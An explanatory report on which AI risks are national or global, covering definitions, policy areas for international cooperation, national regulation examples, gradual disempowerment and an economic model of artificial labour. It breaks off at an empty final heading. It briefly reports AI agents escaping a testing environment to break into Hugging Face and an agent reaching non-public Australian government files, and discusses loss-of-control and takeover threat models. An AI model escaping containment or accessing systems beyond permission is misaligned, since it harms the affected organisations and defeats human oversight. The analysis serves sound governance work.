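# Which risks from AI are global: economic upheaval, loss of control and catastrophic misuse

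## What makes an AI risk global rather than national?

The harms that artificial intelligence (AI) can cause differ in how far they reach. Some fall on people in the country where the cause lies, and that country's parliament, courts and regulators can deal with them. Others begin in one country and injure people in another, and a few might endanger everyone. Politicians, scientists and company heads use the word "global" for several of these, often without saying which they mean, even though the remedies differ. For example, a country can pass a law to stop employers from using a faulty program, but its laws cannot stop a virus that somebody releases abroad.

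Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write an essay, fix a computer program and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a chess program only plays chess. Familiar examples are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. For example, an agent asked to fix a software fault can read the files, write a change, test it and try again if the test fails. This independence is useful but risky, because people have less chance to step in before a mistake does damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

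Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of those responsible for them and cannot be reliably corrected or stopped. A small, temporary case occurred in 2026, when agents from the American company OpenAI escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Hugging Face fought off the intrusion. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for far worse scenarios, in which regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible.

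In catastrophic misuse, by contrast, the AI may do exactly what its user wants. People deliberately use it to cause harm on a very large scale, for example with a pathogen or an attack on a power grid. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

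The last term, externality, comes from economics and means a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party who causes it, such as smoke from a factory that drifts over its neighbours' houses. An AI developer that skips a safety test saves time and money, while people who never bought its product bear some of the risk. If those people live in another country, they have no vote where the developer operates and may struggle to sue it.

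### Four meanings of "global"

A risk can be global just because the harm happens in many countries. Road deaths, for example, occur everywhere, but each country's toll depends mostly on its own roads, drivers and laws. AI's effects on work might follow this pattern. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could perform or assist with tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. These figures show that jobs across the world are exposed to AI, but they don't measure how many will be lost.

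A risk can also be called global because its harm crosses borders. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "AI does not stop at borders and neither do its risks" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for global coordination on AI risks*). That isn't true of all AI risks, and harm that crosses borders can still be small. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) counts any AI harm as cross-border if its effects, scale or causes extend beyond one state's territory. Its smallest example has a single victim, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a foreign bribery scandal. The mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation, but the claim went no further.

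People also call a risk global when no country can protect itself from it alone. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described frontier AI to the UN Security Council in September 2026 as a threat that ignores borders and that "none can contain alone" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). These two points are separate, because a country can have a remedy for a harm that comes partly from abroad. Tran imagines a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on top of an American company's model and gives patients false advice. The American company's liability is unsettled, but local courts could order the local firm to pay or to withdraw the product.

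In the most serious sense, a global risk is one that threatens humanity as a whole. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, told the same meeting that badly managed AI could be such a threat. Scientists who met in Venice had earlier warned, in a statement reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, that loss of control or malicious use could bring catastrophe "for all of humanity". A harm can be global in every other sense without coming close to threatening all of humanity.

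### Four cases

Consider a biased hiring tool, a fraud gang working from abroad, an engineered epidemic, and mass unemployment that arises in every country at once.

| Case | Happens in many countries? | Travels between countries? | Beyond any one country's protection? | Threatens humanity as a whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Only if it sells widely | No | No | No |
| Fraud gang abroad | Not necessarily | Yes | In large part | No |
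| Engineered epidemic | Yes, once it spreads | Yes | Yes | Only at its worst |
| Mass unemployment everywhere | Yes | Not necessarily | Disputed | Disputed |

Suppose a program that ranks job applications marks down everyone over fifty. The applicant, the employer and the law on discrimination are all in one country. If the maker sells the program in forty countries, older applicants lose out in all of them, but each government can still ban it, require tests or let applicants sue. It matters little if the maker is foreign, because the employers using the program are still in the country.

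Harm can cross a border without being widespread. A fraud gang in one country might telephone pensioners in just one other country, using AI to imitate their grandchildren's voices. The victims' government can help by making banks delay suspicious transfers, but it cannot search the gang's offices or arrest its members without the other government's consent.

An engineered epidemic spreads across borders with infected travelers. A country can stockpile vaccines and close its airports, but it has no authority over a foreign laboratory where someone makes the pathogen, perhaps with an AI model's advice. Only an extreme pathogen would threaten humanity as a whole by stopping every society from working. A disease that spread slowly or killed few of those infected could still cause enormous suffering while leaving most societies working.

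Mass unemployment is hard to classify as global or national. Suppose AI comes to do most paid work more cheaply than people can, and employers everywhere dismiss their staff within a few years. This could happen without anything crossing a border, with banks in Lagos and Lyon each replacing their own clerks. Each government could in principle tax the profits and pay its citizens an income. It is disputed whether a government could do this in practice, with companies and rival states free to undercut it, and whether people would stay poor or powerless for good. The fact that the harm strikes everywhere at the same time does not settle either question.

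The scale of a risk does not by itself prove that countries must act together. A danger could threaten all of humanity even if every country could prevent its own share of the harm. If each government separately made the same mistake, the result might be ruin for everyone, even though no country had harmed another.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents a flowchart of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Separate criteria cover how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires several countries to coordinate, and whether permanent damage in one country has consequences for others. A severe harm that requires such coordination is escalated to the international level. A few events are escalated immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm: AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or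 nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer's loss of control over its system.

The team then applied the flowchart to ten incidents. A state's AI-assisted espionage campaign qualified for an international response, but an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin did not, despite its alarming subject.

The flowchart did not work well for harm that is mild for most people, constant and present everywhere. OpenAI's own figures suggest that about 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues found that harm of this sort permanently satisfies the cross-border tests. The trigger for an international response would be meaningless if such harm always set it off, but a serious problem would be overlooked if it never did. They propose watching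 instead for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, as banks do with losses from fraud. Unemployment that rose in every country would raise the same difficulty, because a test for spread cannot easily distinguish harm that is everywhere from harm that has moved from place to place.

### Four classes of risk

The cases fall into four classes. A *national risk* is a harm whose causes and victims are mostly within one country, which can reduce it through its own laws. The hiring tool is a national risk if only one country's employers use it. If employers in forty countries use it, it becomes a *widespread national risk*, a harm that many countries suffer at once, each largely from causes it could govern itself. A *cross-border risk* is a harm to people in some countries caused by acts or failures in another, as with the fraud gang. A *humanity-wide risk* is a danger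 that could kill, disempower or permanently impoverish people everywhere, leaving no unaffected society to help with recovery.

Whether a risk is national, widespread national or cross-border depends on where its causes and victims are, not on how severe it is. A purely national disaster can do far more damage than a cross-border harm such as the defamation of one mayor abroad. Humanity-wide risk is defined by the extent of the damage, so it can arise in more than one way. The damage might spread from a single source, as with an extreme pathogen, or build up from changes that each country made at home.

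The same kind of event can therefore fall into different classes. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website and reached files that were not public. That episode was cross-border, because an American company's system caused harm in Australia, but it did not endanger humanity. A system that no one could stop would be a humanity-wide danger. Mass unemployment is, on its face, a widespread national risk. To class it as humanity-wide, one would also have to argue that the damage would be permanent or that people would lose the power to repair it.

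### Why the class matters

A risk is national if a country's own law can remove it, and global if it can't. Waiting for a treaty on a national risk wastes time. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis 2024) notes that cooperation between states is complex and costly and that not every AI issue needs it. The paper gives four reasons why states might still cooperate. The first two are cross-border externalities and regulatory arbitrage, where a company moves an activity to a country with weaker rules to escape stricter ones. The other two are that states differ in their capacity to govern AI, and that they may want compatible rules so that companies do not face conflicting demands. These last two reasons can apply even to a purely national risk. For example, a small country might want foreign help in testing hiring software that it could ban under its own law. Joint action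 can therefore be useful without being necessary, and people arguing about AI treaties often confuse the two.

Whether a risk is global or national also affects whether anyone would be left to help. After most disasters, help comes from outside. Tran gives the example of the EU's Civil Protection Mechanism, under which member states must send support quickly and share resources in an emergency. Such schemes work because some members are unharmed. Similarly, when one country's policy on AI and jobs fails, others can learn from it and choose differently, provided they have not all failed in the same few years. A disaster that affected all of humanity would leave no one to help and no chance to try a different policy. This is a reason to spend more on preventing such a disaster than its probability alone might suggest, and to be strict about which risks count as global.

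### What is in dispute

Two questions remain: whether economic change driven by AI counts as a risk to all of humanity, and which AI risks require states to act together and which each government can manage on its own.

Many of the best-known warnings about AI leave out unemployment. Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) names three categories of catastrophic risk: destruction by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control. Bengio gave much the same list at the Security Council, where Amodei's two major risks were misuse and loss of control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). These lists are short, and leaving unemployment out of them doesn't show that it isn't a global risk. Concentration of power could also have economic causes, if the owners of AI came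 to need hardly anyone's labour.

Other researchers think economic change could end in disaster for everyone through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human work and judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar outcome, passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer their own society, even though no system has evaded anyone's orders. Economists disagree even about the milder forecasts. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others expect wages and employment to fall sharply if AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks. Experts also disagree about loss of control, which some consider implausible and others think could end in human extinction.

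Governments disagree about joint action. At the Security Council meeting, China's ambassador called for closer international cooperation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said international bodies should help countries build their own expertise, not set up a global system of regulation.

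## Which AI harms can a country handle by itself?

Dennis and colleagues examined nine areas of AI policy to find out where states would gain most from cooperating. They assessed each area against their four reasons for joint action: cross-border externalities, regulatory arbitrage, uneven governance capacity and interoperability. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published their paper in November 2024.

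### Four reasons to act together

A government has less reason to regulate a harm that falls largely on people in other countries. Suppose a company sells voice-cloning software without checking who buys it. The country where it operates gains jobs and tax revenue, but many of the people fraudsters call using cloned voices live elsewhere. A government that counts only its own citizens' losses will probably make its rules too weak. An international agreement can correct this, because each country accepts stricter rules at home in return for protection from other countries' companies.

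Regulatory arbitrage undermines rules that a government wants. Tshilidzi Marwala, in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares it to merchants docking a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. If one country demands strict stress tests of advanced models, a developer might move its work to a country that doesn't. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* points out that companies can reach strict countries through intermediaries, so the developer could keep its old customers. The strict country would then lose the industry and still receive the untested product. Marwala is arguing about incentives, however, and names no developer that has moved for this reason.

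Some states lack the governance capacity to do the work that their own laws require. Partnership on AI (2026), a non-profit organisation, studied this problem for AI assurance, the testing and auditing that shows whether a system deserves trust. Assurance takes time, infrastructure and highly specialised staff, and developing countries often have to cover many languages and cultures. For example, a health ministry that wants to check a medical chatbot in six languages needs test questions in all six, and clinicians who can grade the answers.

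Interoperability is the ability of different countries' rules to work together. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for common technical standards, warns that one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk. A firm that makes software for reading X-rays might then have to pay for two assessments of the same product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says incompatible standards can also make safety measures less effective, which can harm patients.

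### Nine areas of policy

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits from joint action in five areas and lower or mixed benefits in the other four.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit from joint action |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of compute providers | Rules for companies that rent out the computing power behind AI | Strong |
| Content provenance | Labels or records that show where a picture, video or text came from | Strong |
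| Model evaluations | Tests of what a model can do and how it fails | Strong |
| Incident monitoring | Collecting reports of AI failures and learning from them | Strong |
| Risk management protocols | Procedures by which developers find and reduce dangers | Strong |
| Data privacy | Protection of personal information | Lower or mixed |
| Data provenance | Records of where a model's training data came from | Lower or mixed |
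| Chip distribution | Control over who gets advanced AI chips | Lower or mixed |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment of particular groups | Lower or mixed |

Content provenance labels, which record how a file was made, become more informative with each country that requires them. C2PA, a group of technology and media companies, has a standard for attaching these labels to files. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) notes that a number of models, in the United States and elsewhere, are outside the scheme, and that people may be able to strip the labels with freely available software. A country that makes its own companies label AI pictures will therefore still receive unlabelled ones from abroad, and its citizens can't take a missing label as a sign that a picture is genuine. An agreement between countries would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't stop people from stripping labels. I-CONnect's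 *Governing A.I. Across Borders* suggests that the World Intellectual Property Organization could coordinate a certification system, with stricter checks for political messages and financial advertisements than for harmless content.

Many AI developers rent the chips they use to train and run their models from compute providers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US government require these providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. Officials could then learn of sudden advances in AI and close loopholes in export controls. The main difficulty is that a customer who fails the check could rent from a provider in a country without one, so the scheme works better if all the countries with large data centres adopt it.

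Bias is different because one country's law usually covers everyone involved, as with the hiring tool that marks down older applicants. Countries also disagree about which groups to protect and what to ask of employers, and a country that bans age discrimination at home loses little if its neighbour doesn't. But Ashton-Hart's *Avoiding an AI race that nobody wins* argues that a model whose trainers come mainly from one culture will pick up that culture's biases, and concludes that reducing bias takes global cooperation at every stage of a model's life. *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025), from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, similarly warns that models trained on skewed data are likely to ignore some social and cultural settings. A government can by itself forbid biased decisions, but it may need help from people in other countries to get a less biased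 model.

For the four weaker areas, Dennis and colleagues recommend either national rules or a lighter form of international cooperation. A weaker rating doesn't always mean that any country could manage alone, and chip distribution is the clearest example. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips, and they can restrict sales without consulting other countries, which may be one reason why a broad agreement would add little. Countries that don't make these chips have hardly any say over who gets them.

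### Harms with a local firm to hold responsible

The company that builds a model often isn't the one that uses it on the public. In *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024) use the term "developer states" for countries where companies build the leading general-purpose models, mainly the United States and China. Nearly all other countries are only "deployer states", where businesses adapt those models to particular tasks, such as sorting job applications.

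Hacker and colleagues argue that even a small deployer state can enforce its own rules on such businesses. The businesses operate on its territory, so it can fine them without help from abroad. There are also likely to be many of them, which makes it harder for them to lobby together for lax enforcement, and a business that obeys the law has a reason to take action against a competitor that breaks it. The argument depends on a prediction that the market for AI applications will stay competitive, so Hacker and colleagues tell governments to prevent concentration first.

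Hiring is a good example of this. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans software that reads emotions in job interviews. According to Commenda, a business-services company, the ban applied to a feature of HireVue, an American maker of video-interview software, which had cut back its analysis of applicants' faces three years earlier. HireVue's contracts make its customers responsible for much of the compliance, so a European regulator can act against an employer that uses a banned feature.

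Lending works in much the same way, since a bank generally needs a licence from the country where it lends. A regulator can make the bank explain its refusals, order it to stop using a program, and fine it. Detecting discrimination is harder. To find out whether a model marks down an ethnic group, someone has to know which applicants belong to it, and Hacker and colleagues point out that European data protection law often forbids collecting that information. The AI Act makes an exception only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Europe can remove this obstacle by changing its own laws.

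Even part of a country can do a lot to govern medical AI, as the American state of Utah shows. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive a state rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's director, Zach Boyd, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the aim is to let a company work outside the normal rules for a while and see whether the state benefits. He mentioned long waits, high prices and a shortage of health workers.

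One pilot in Utah lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions a physician has already written. At first, a physician checks every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. Once the AI has handled 250 prescriptions in a group of medicines and met its benchmarks, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may let it send renewals in that group directly, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The pilot excludes controlled substances, and the company must insure itself against malpractice claims or set aside money for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires monthly reports, preserves patients' right to sue, and lets the state end the arrangement at any time for any reason.

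In October 2026 Utah went further and let another company, Nolla Health, use AI to write new prescriptions for acne, limited to eight creams and gels. A physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot excludes severe acne and pregnant patients, and that Nolla must report any harmful reaction within 24 hours.

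Utah can debate and change its medical AI pilots without consulting any foreign government. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and warned that the pilot put residents at risk, HealthDay reports. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answered the letter the next day. Utah kept the pilot but dropped two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still doubts that an AI working alone can meet the standards required of doctors.

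Utah's power has limits, but most of them come from the American constitution. The state can relax only its own rules, so the federal Food and Drug Administration keeps its authority over medical software and devices. Utah also can't decide what other states allow, and Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* says the renewal pilot raises questions for pharmacies and providers that work across state lines. Federal law could settle those questions, so the country can still handle the risk of a wrong prescription by itself, even where one state can't. A fault in an outside supplier's model would be harder to deal with, because Utah could stop the app that used the model but would have much less power to make the supplier fix it.

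### Harms that reach people directly

Privacy is easy to protect when a company needs the government's permission. Utah's draft agreement with Doctronic requires the company to guard patients' data as if it were a public body, and forbids it to sell that data. Large technology companies rarely need such permission. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives regulators wide powers, but for a long time they enforced it weakly against these companies. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Filippo Lancieri, who attributes this to the companies' great market power and to their knowing far more about their systems than regulators do. Several of the companies have their European headquarters inside the EU, so the difficulty of enforcing the law across borders was only part of the problem.

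The US Federal Trade Commission uses an older law against unfair and deceptive business practices to deal with misconduct involving AI, according to Network Law Review. The agency's reach depends on whether a company has staff, money or customers in the country that it would not want to lose, and an obscure foreign website may have none.

This difficulty is greatest for harm to children, because a child can talk to a chatbot at home with no school, clinic or employer in between. American states have begun to regulate the companies directly, and six passed laws on chatbots in roughly the first nine months of 2025, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2025). Illinois banned AI from conducting therapy with clients, and California set requirements, in force since January 2026, for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. These laws protect both children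 and adults, and they can work well against a company that wants to keep doing business in California. A government could try to block a foreign service that ignored its laws, but some teenagers would get around the block.

AI-generated sexual images are a similar case. A 2026 Utah law lets people take action against anyone who uses AI to make intimate images of them without their consent, so a teenager can use it against a classmate. But if the culprit is an anonymous stranger abroad, the harm is a cross-border risk, and the police need another country's help, as they would with a foreign fraud gang. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists the lack of standard procedures for such help as a separate problem and suggests the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, as a model.

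Most of these harms are national risks that occur in many countries at once. Governments often adopt similar rules without a treaty. For example, Network Law Review finds that different countries' rules on children's privacy share principles such as parental consent.

### Limits of the framework

Dennis and colleagues rate policy tools rather than dangers, and the same tool can deal with dangers of very different reach. An evaluation might reveal that a model marks down older job applicants, or that it can help someone make a pathogen. The strong rating for joint action on model evaluations therefore doesn't show that every harm an evaluation might reveal is global. A single danger may also call for several tools. Fraud with cloned voices involves both content provenance, where they rate joint action highly, and data privacy, where they don't. None of the nine areas concerns jobs, wages or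 taxes, so the ratings don't show whether each country can handle mass unemployment by itself.

The paper also came out before the incidents of 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment, so the harm began in a test, which is normally a way to find dangers before they hurt anyone. Such incidents strengthen the case for cooperation on evaluations and incident monitoring, which Dennis and colleagues had already rated highly. They give little reason to change the lower ratings for bias and privacy.

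Even when a harm is local, the only firm able to fix it may be abroad. For example, a bank in Lesotho might use an American model to summarise loan applications, and unfairly refuse some applicants because the model often misreads Sesotho, the national language. The country's regulator could end this harm by ordering the bank to stop using the model. But it couldn't make the developer improve the model's Sesotho, and if the alternative is a slow and expensive paper system, some applicants may be worse off after the ban.

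Hacker and colleagues accept that deployers can't remove every risk in a general-purpose model, and that only a few governments have the power to enforce their rules abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins add in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that states with AI data centres on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI, an advantage most small countries lack. Compensation from the developer would be as uncertain as in Tran's hypothetical case of a medical chatbot.

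### Why a small state may need help

A regulator with full legal power over a harm may lack the staff to use that power. In 2024 the planned budget of the EU's new AI Office was 46.5 million euros, while Britain had set aside 116 million euros for its AI Safety Institute, according to Hacker and colleagues. Many countries could not afford either. Even Utah, which is not poor, asks clinicians from other parts of the United States to review its medical pilots, and plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. A small country may have no outside experts who share its language and laws.

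Some of this help is already free. Hacker and colleagues mention AI Verify, an open-source tool for testing models, and the evaluations carried out by Britain's institute. Marwala recommends that countries with few regulators build their laws on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) instead of designing a complex system themselves. A small state could accept such help from one willing partner without waiting for a treaty among all the major powers.

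Standards might also give small states some influence over foreign developers. Standards bodies usually give each country's representative one vote. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that follow recognised standards can count as complying with the law, and American and Chinese developers want to sell in Europe. A group of small countries that shaped a standard could therefore affect how those developers build their models. Hacker and colleagues concede that large jurisdictions would still have more influence. *Position* also warns that standards can shut out firms from poorer countries unless they are open and cheap to follow.

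An imported test in English won't reveal that a model misreads Sesotho. To catch such errors, Lesotho needs Sesotho speakers who know how to test a model, and other countries can help by training them and paying for their computing power.

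## How could AI-driven economic change threaten humanity as a whole?

Mass unemployment would threaten humanity as a whole only if the damage were permanent or people lost the power to repair it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could gradually lose that power without a rogue AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do, as companies and governments handed over work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better.

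### Why institutions serve people

Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, choosing between shops and going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that these systems can't run without people. A government that let its population starve would soon run out of taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. It is easy to overlook how much this need protects people, because no society has ever managed without them.

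A café sells coffee because people will pay for it, and they can pay because somebody else needs their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy. The labour share, the part of national income that people receive for their work, is about 60%. If AI did most of the work, that money would go to the owners of AI instead, and businesses would have less reason to make what everybody else wants.

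Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. AI might be able to do that other work too. A company can copy a trained AI as often as it can pay for the computing power, while each person needs years of training. Even the expectation of automation could speed it up. If students think AI will soon do the work of translators, fewer will study languages, and employers will then have fewer translators to hire and more reason to use AI.

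*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) traces economies' need for workers over a longer period. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and people were plentiful, so most people earned just enough to survive. Afterwards labour became the scarce resource, and wages rose along with output, which has grown about twentyfold in advanced countries. If machines could replace people perfectly, labour would no longer be scarce. But the same history shows that being needed is not enough to make people powerful, since medieval lords needed their peasants' work but gave them no vote.

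States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they need most citizens to obey the law without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is partly why states built schools and extended political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. AI could make states less dependent on people in all these ways. A government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies, watch its citizens with automated surveillance, and send machines to break up a protest.

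The argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote and recommended most of what people read. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their posts became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in another company's model. The harm was small, and people did much of the spreading.

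### How one loss could lead to another

These systems might keep each other in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence runs both ways. If AI made people poor, for example, voters could elect a government that taxed the AI companies and shared out the money. But companies that grew rich from AI could also use their wealth to sway governments and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. As they grew richer, they could spend more on winning rules that made them richer still.

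Government support for people who lose their jobs to AI could also make them less able to resist the government. Suppose most citizens lose their jobs and live on monthly payments from the government, which gets its money from AI companies. If the government later cancels an election, citizens will have less power to resist than they had as workers, because it no longer needs their taxes, and they will risk losing the payments they live on.

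People might lose influence while living well, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. They would be richer than today and still hold elections, but their ministers would rely on AI to draft the laws and even to explain what the law is. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs although the economy as a whole was rich. For example, the owners of data centres might outbid a town's residents for its land and electricity. Food and heating could then become too expensive for many people, while entertainment and advice were almost free.

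The claim that the loss would be permanent rests on the same idea. In the past, a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed, because it still depended on people. An automated state might survive, because strikes would not hurt it and it might detect revolts before they began. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Depending on AI does not by itself meet this test. A country that lets AI run its power grid, but keeps engineers who could take over again, has not lost control of the grid.

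No country has gone through the whole process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Several steps have historical parallels, but their combination is a prediction.

### The comparison with oil states

The closest parallel is with rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from a resource such as oil. A ruler who can sell oil has little need to tax, and citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics. The ruler can also use the money to keep the army and powerful families loyal. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, note that mineral-rich economies often have ruling monarchs or a few oligarchs, wide gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom. Workers in these economies also tend to receive a low share of national income, as they would in a highly automated economy.

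Norway is the best-known exception. It puts its oil profits into a public investment fund that probably benefits most of its citizens. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in the 1960s, which suggests that the institutions a country has when the money arrives matter a great deal. This is encouraging for countries that are already democratic.

In other ways the comparison may understate the danger from AI. An oil state still needs people to staff its army, hospitals and ministries, and AI might do much of that work as well. Its citizens can sometimes emigrate to a country that wants their labour, but people would have nowhere to go if AI had made labour unnecessary everywhere. So although the record of oil states supports the claim that governments treat people better when they need them, it doesn't show what would happen under a government that hardly needed people at all.

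### A model of an economy with artificial labour

Economists can state part of this argument precisely. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, describe an economy that uses capital, human labour and artificial labour. Artificial labour does tasks that would otherwise need a person, but an investor can buy it, own it and multiply it like a machine. The model has two equations:

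Y = K^α M^(1−α)

M = [(1−β)a^θ L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Y | Total output, which is also total income |
| K | Physical capital, such as buildings and ordinary machines |
| L | The amount of human labour |
| Λ | The capacity of artificial labour, counting both quantity and quality |
| M | Human and artificial labour combined |
| β | The share of tasks that AI does, from 0 (none) to 1 (all) |
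| a | How capable AI is at helping people with the tasks they still do |
| θ | How strongly that help raises what people contribute |
| α | The share of income that goes to the owners of physical capital |
| ρ | How easily artificial labour can stand in for people, from 0 (less easily) to 1 (perfectly) |

The second equation combines the work of people and AI, and the first combines that work with capital. Edhan and Hellman assume competitive markets, in which each unit of an input earns what an extra unit would add to output. Capital owners then receive a fraction α of all income. Workers and the owners of AI divide the rest in proportion to the two terms inside the square brackets, so labour income is (1−α)Y × (1−β)a^θ L^ρ / M^ρ.

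Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy and not as a forecast, that K, L and a all equal 1, with α = 1/3 and ρ = 1/2. At first AI does half of the tasks (β = 0.5) and has the same capacity as the human workforce (Λ = 1). M and Y then both equal 1, and the owners of capital, the owners of AI and workers each receive a third of the income.

| Share of tasks AI does (β) | Artificial labour (Λ) | Output | Labour share | Labour income |
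|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 9.7 | 6% | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 7% | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 19.0 | 0.7% | 0.14 |

If artificial labour grows a hundredfold while AI still does only half of the tasks, the labour share falls from 33% to 6%. Labour income still rises, from 0.33 to about 0.59, because total output grows more than enough to offset the smaller share. The tasks that only people can do become more valuable because there is much more of everything else to combine with them.

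If AI then takes over 90% of the tasks, output rises to about 19 times its starting level, but labour income drops to about 0.14, less than half of what workers earned at the start. Workers do worst if AI takes over more tasks but is no more productive at them than they were. Output then stays at 1, labour income falls to 0.07, and the income workers lose goes to owners.

Whether more artificial labour helps workers also depends on how easily it can replace them. Edhan and Hellman prove that, with everything else fixed, more artificial labour raises labour income if ρ is below 1−α and lowers it if ρ is above. In the example, the threshold is 2/3. If ρ were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the same hundredfold growth in artificial labour would cut labour income from 0.33 to about 0.20, even though AI still did only half the tasks.

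AI can also raise labour income by making people more productive at their remaining work. When AI does 90% of the tasks and Λ is 100, labour income would return to 0.33 if AI tools made each worker nearly six times as productive. The model therefore predicts that wages will fall only if AI takes over tasks faster than it makes people better at the others.

Jobs can also survive after AI becomes able to do many of their tasks. Suppose a job has five core tasks, each with an independent 90% chance of being one that AI can do. The chance that AI can do all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so about 41% of such jobs would still need a person. As AI becomes able to do the last few tasks, these jobs disappear too, but average pay in the remaining ones can hold steady or even rise. High salaries among people who still have jobs would therefore be a poor measure of how workers as a whole were doing.

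### When automation no longer needs workers' savings

Workers also help to pay for automation. They save part of their wages in banks and pension funds, which lend to companies or buy their shares. If automation cut wages too quickly, there could be too little money to invest in further automation. Edhan and Hellman use the term "automation breakaway" for the point at which the savings of the owners of capital and AI can cover the whole cost of maintaining the system and automating more tasks.

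For example, suppose this cost is 20 billion dollars a year. If the owners save 15 billion and workers save 10 billion, automation still depends on the workers' savings, but it no longer does once the owners save 20 billion. This could happen while people still do many tasks, and whether their wages are rising or falling. In the model, automation can even pay for itself while lowering output, if it shifts enough income from workers to the owners of AI.

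Breakaway would end one of the ways the economy depends on ordinary people, as expected from the disempowerment argument. But the model contains no government, army or elections, and it doesn't specify who owns the AI. If workers' pension funds owned most of it, the people who lost wages would also gain income as owners.

### If AI could do every job

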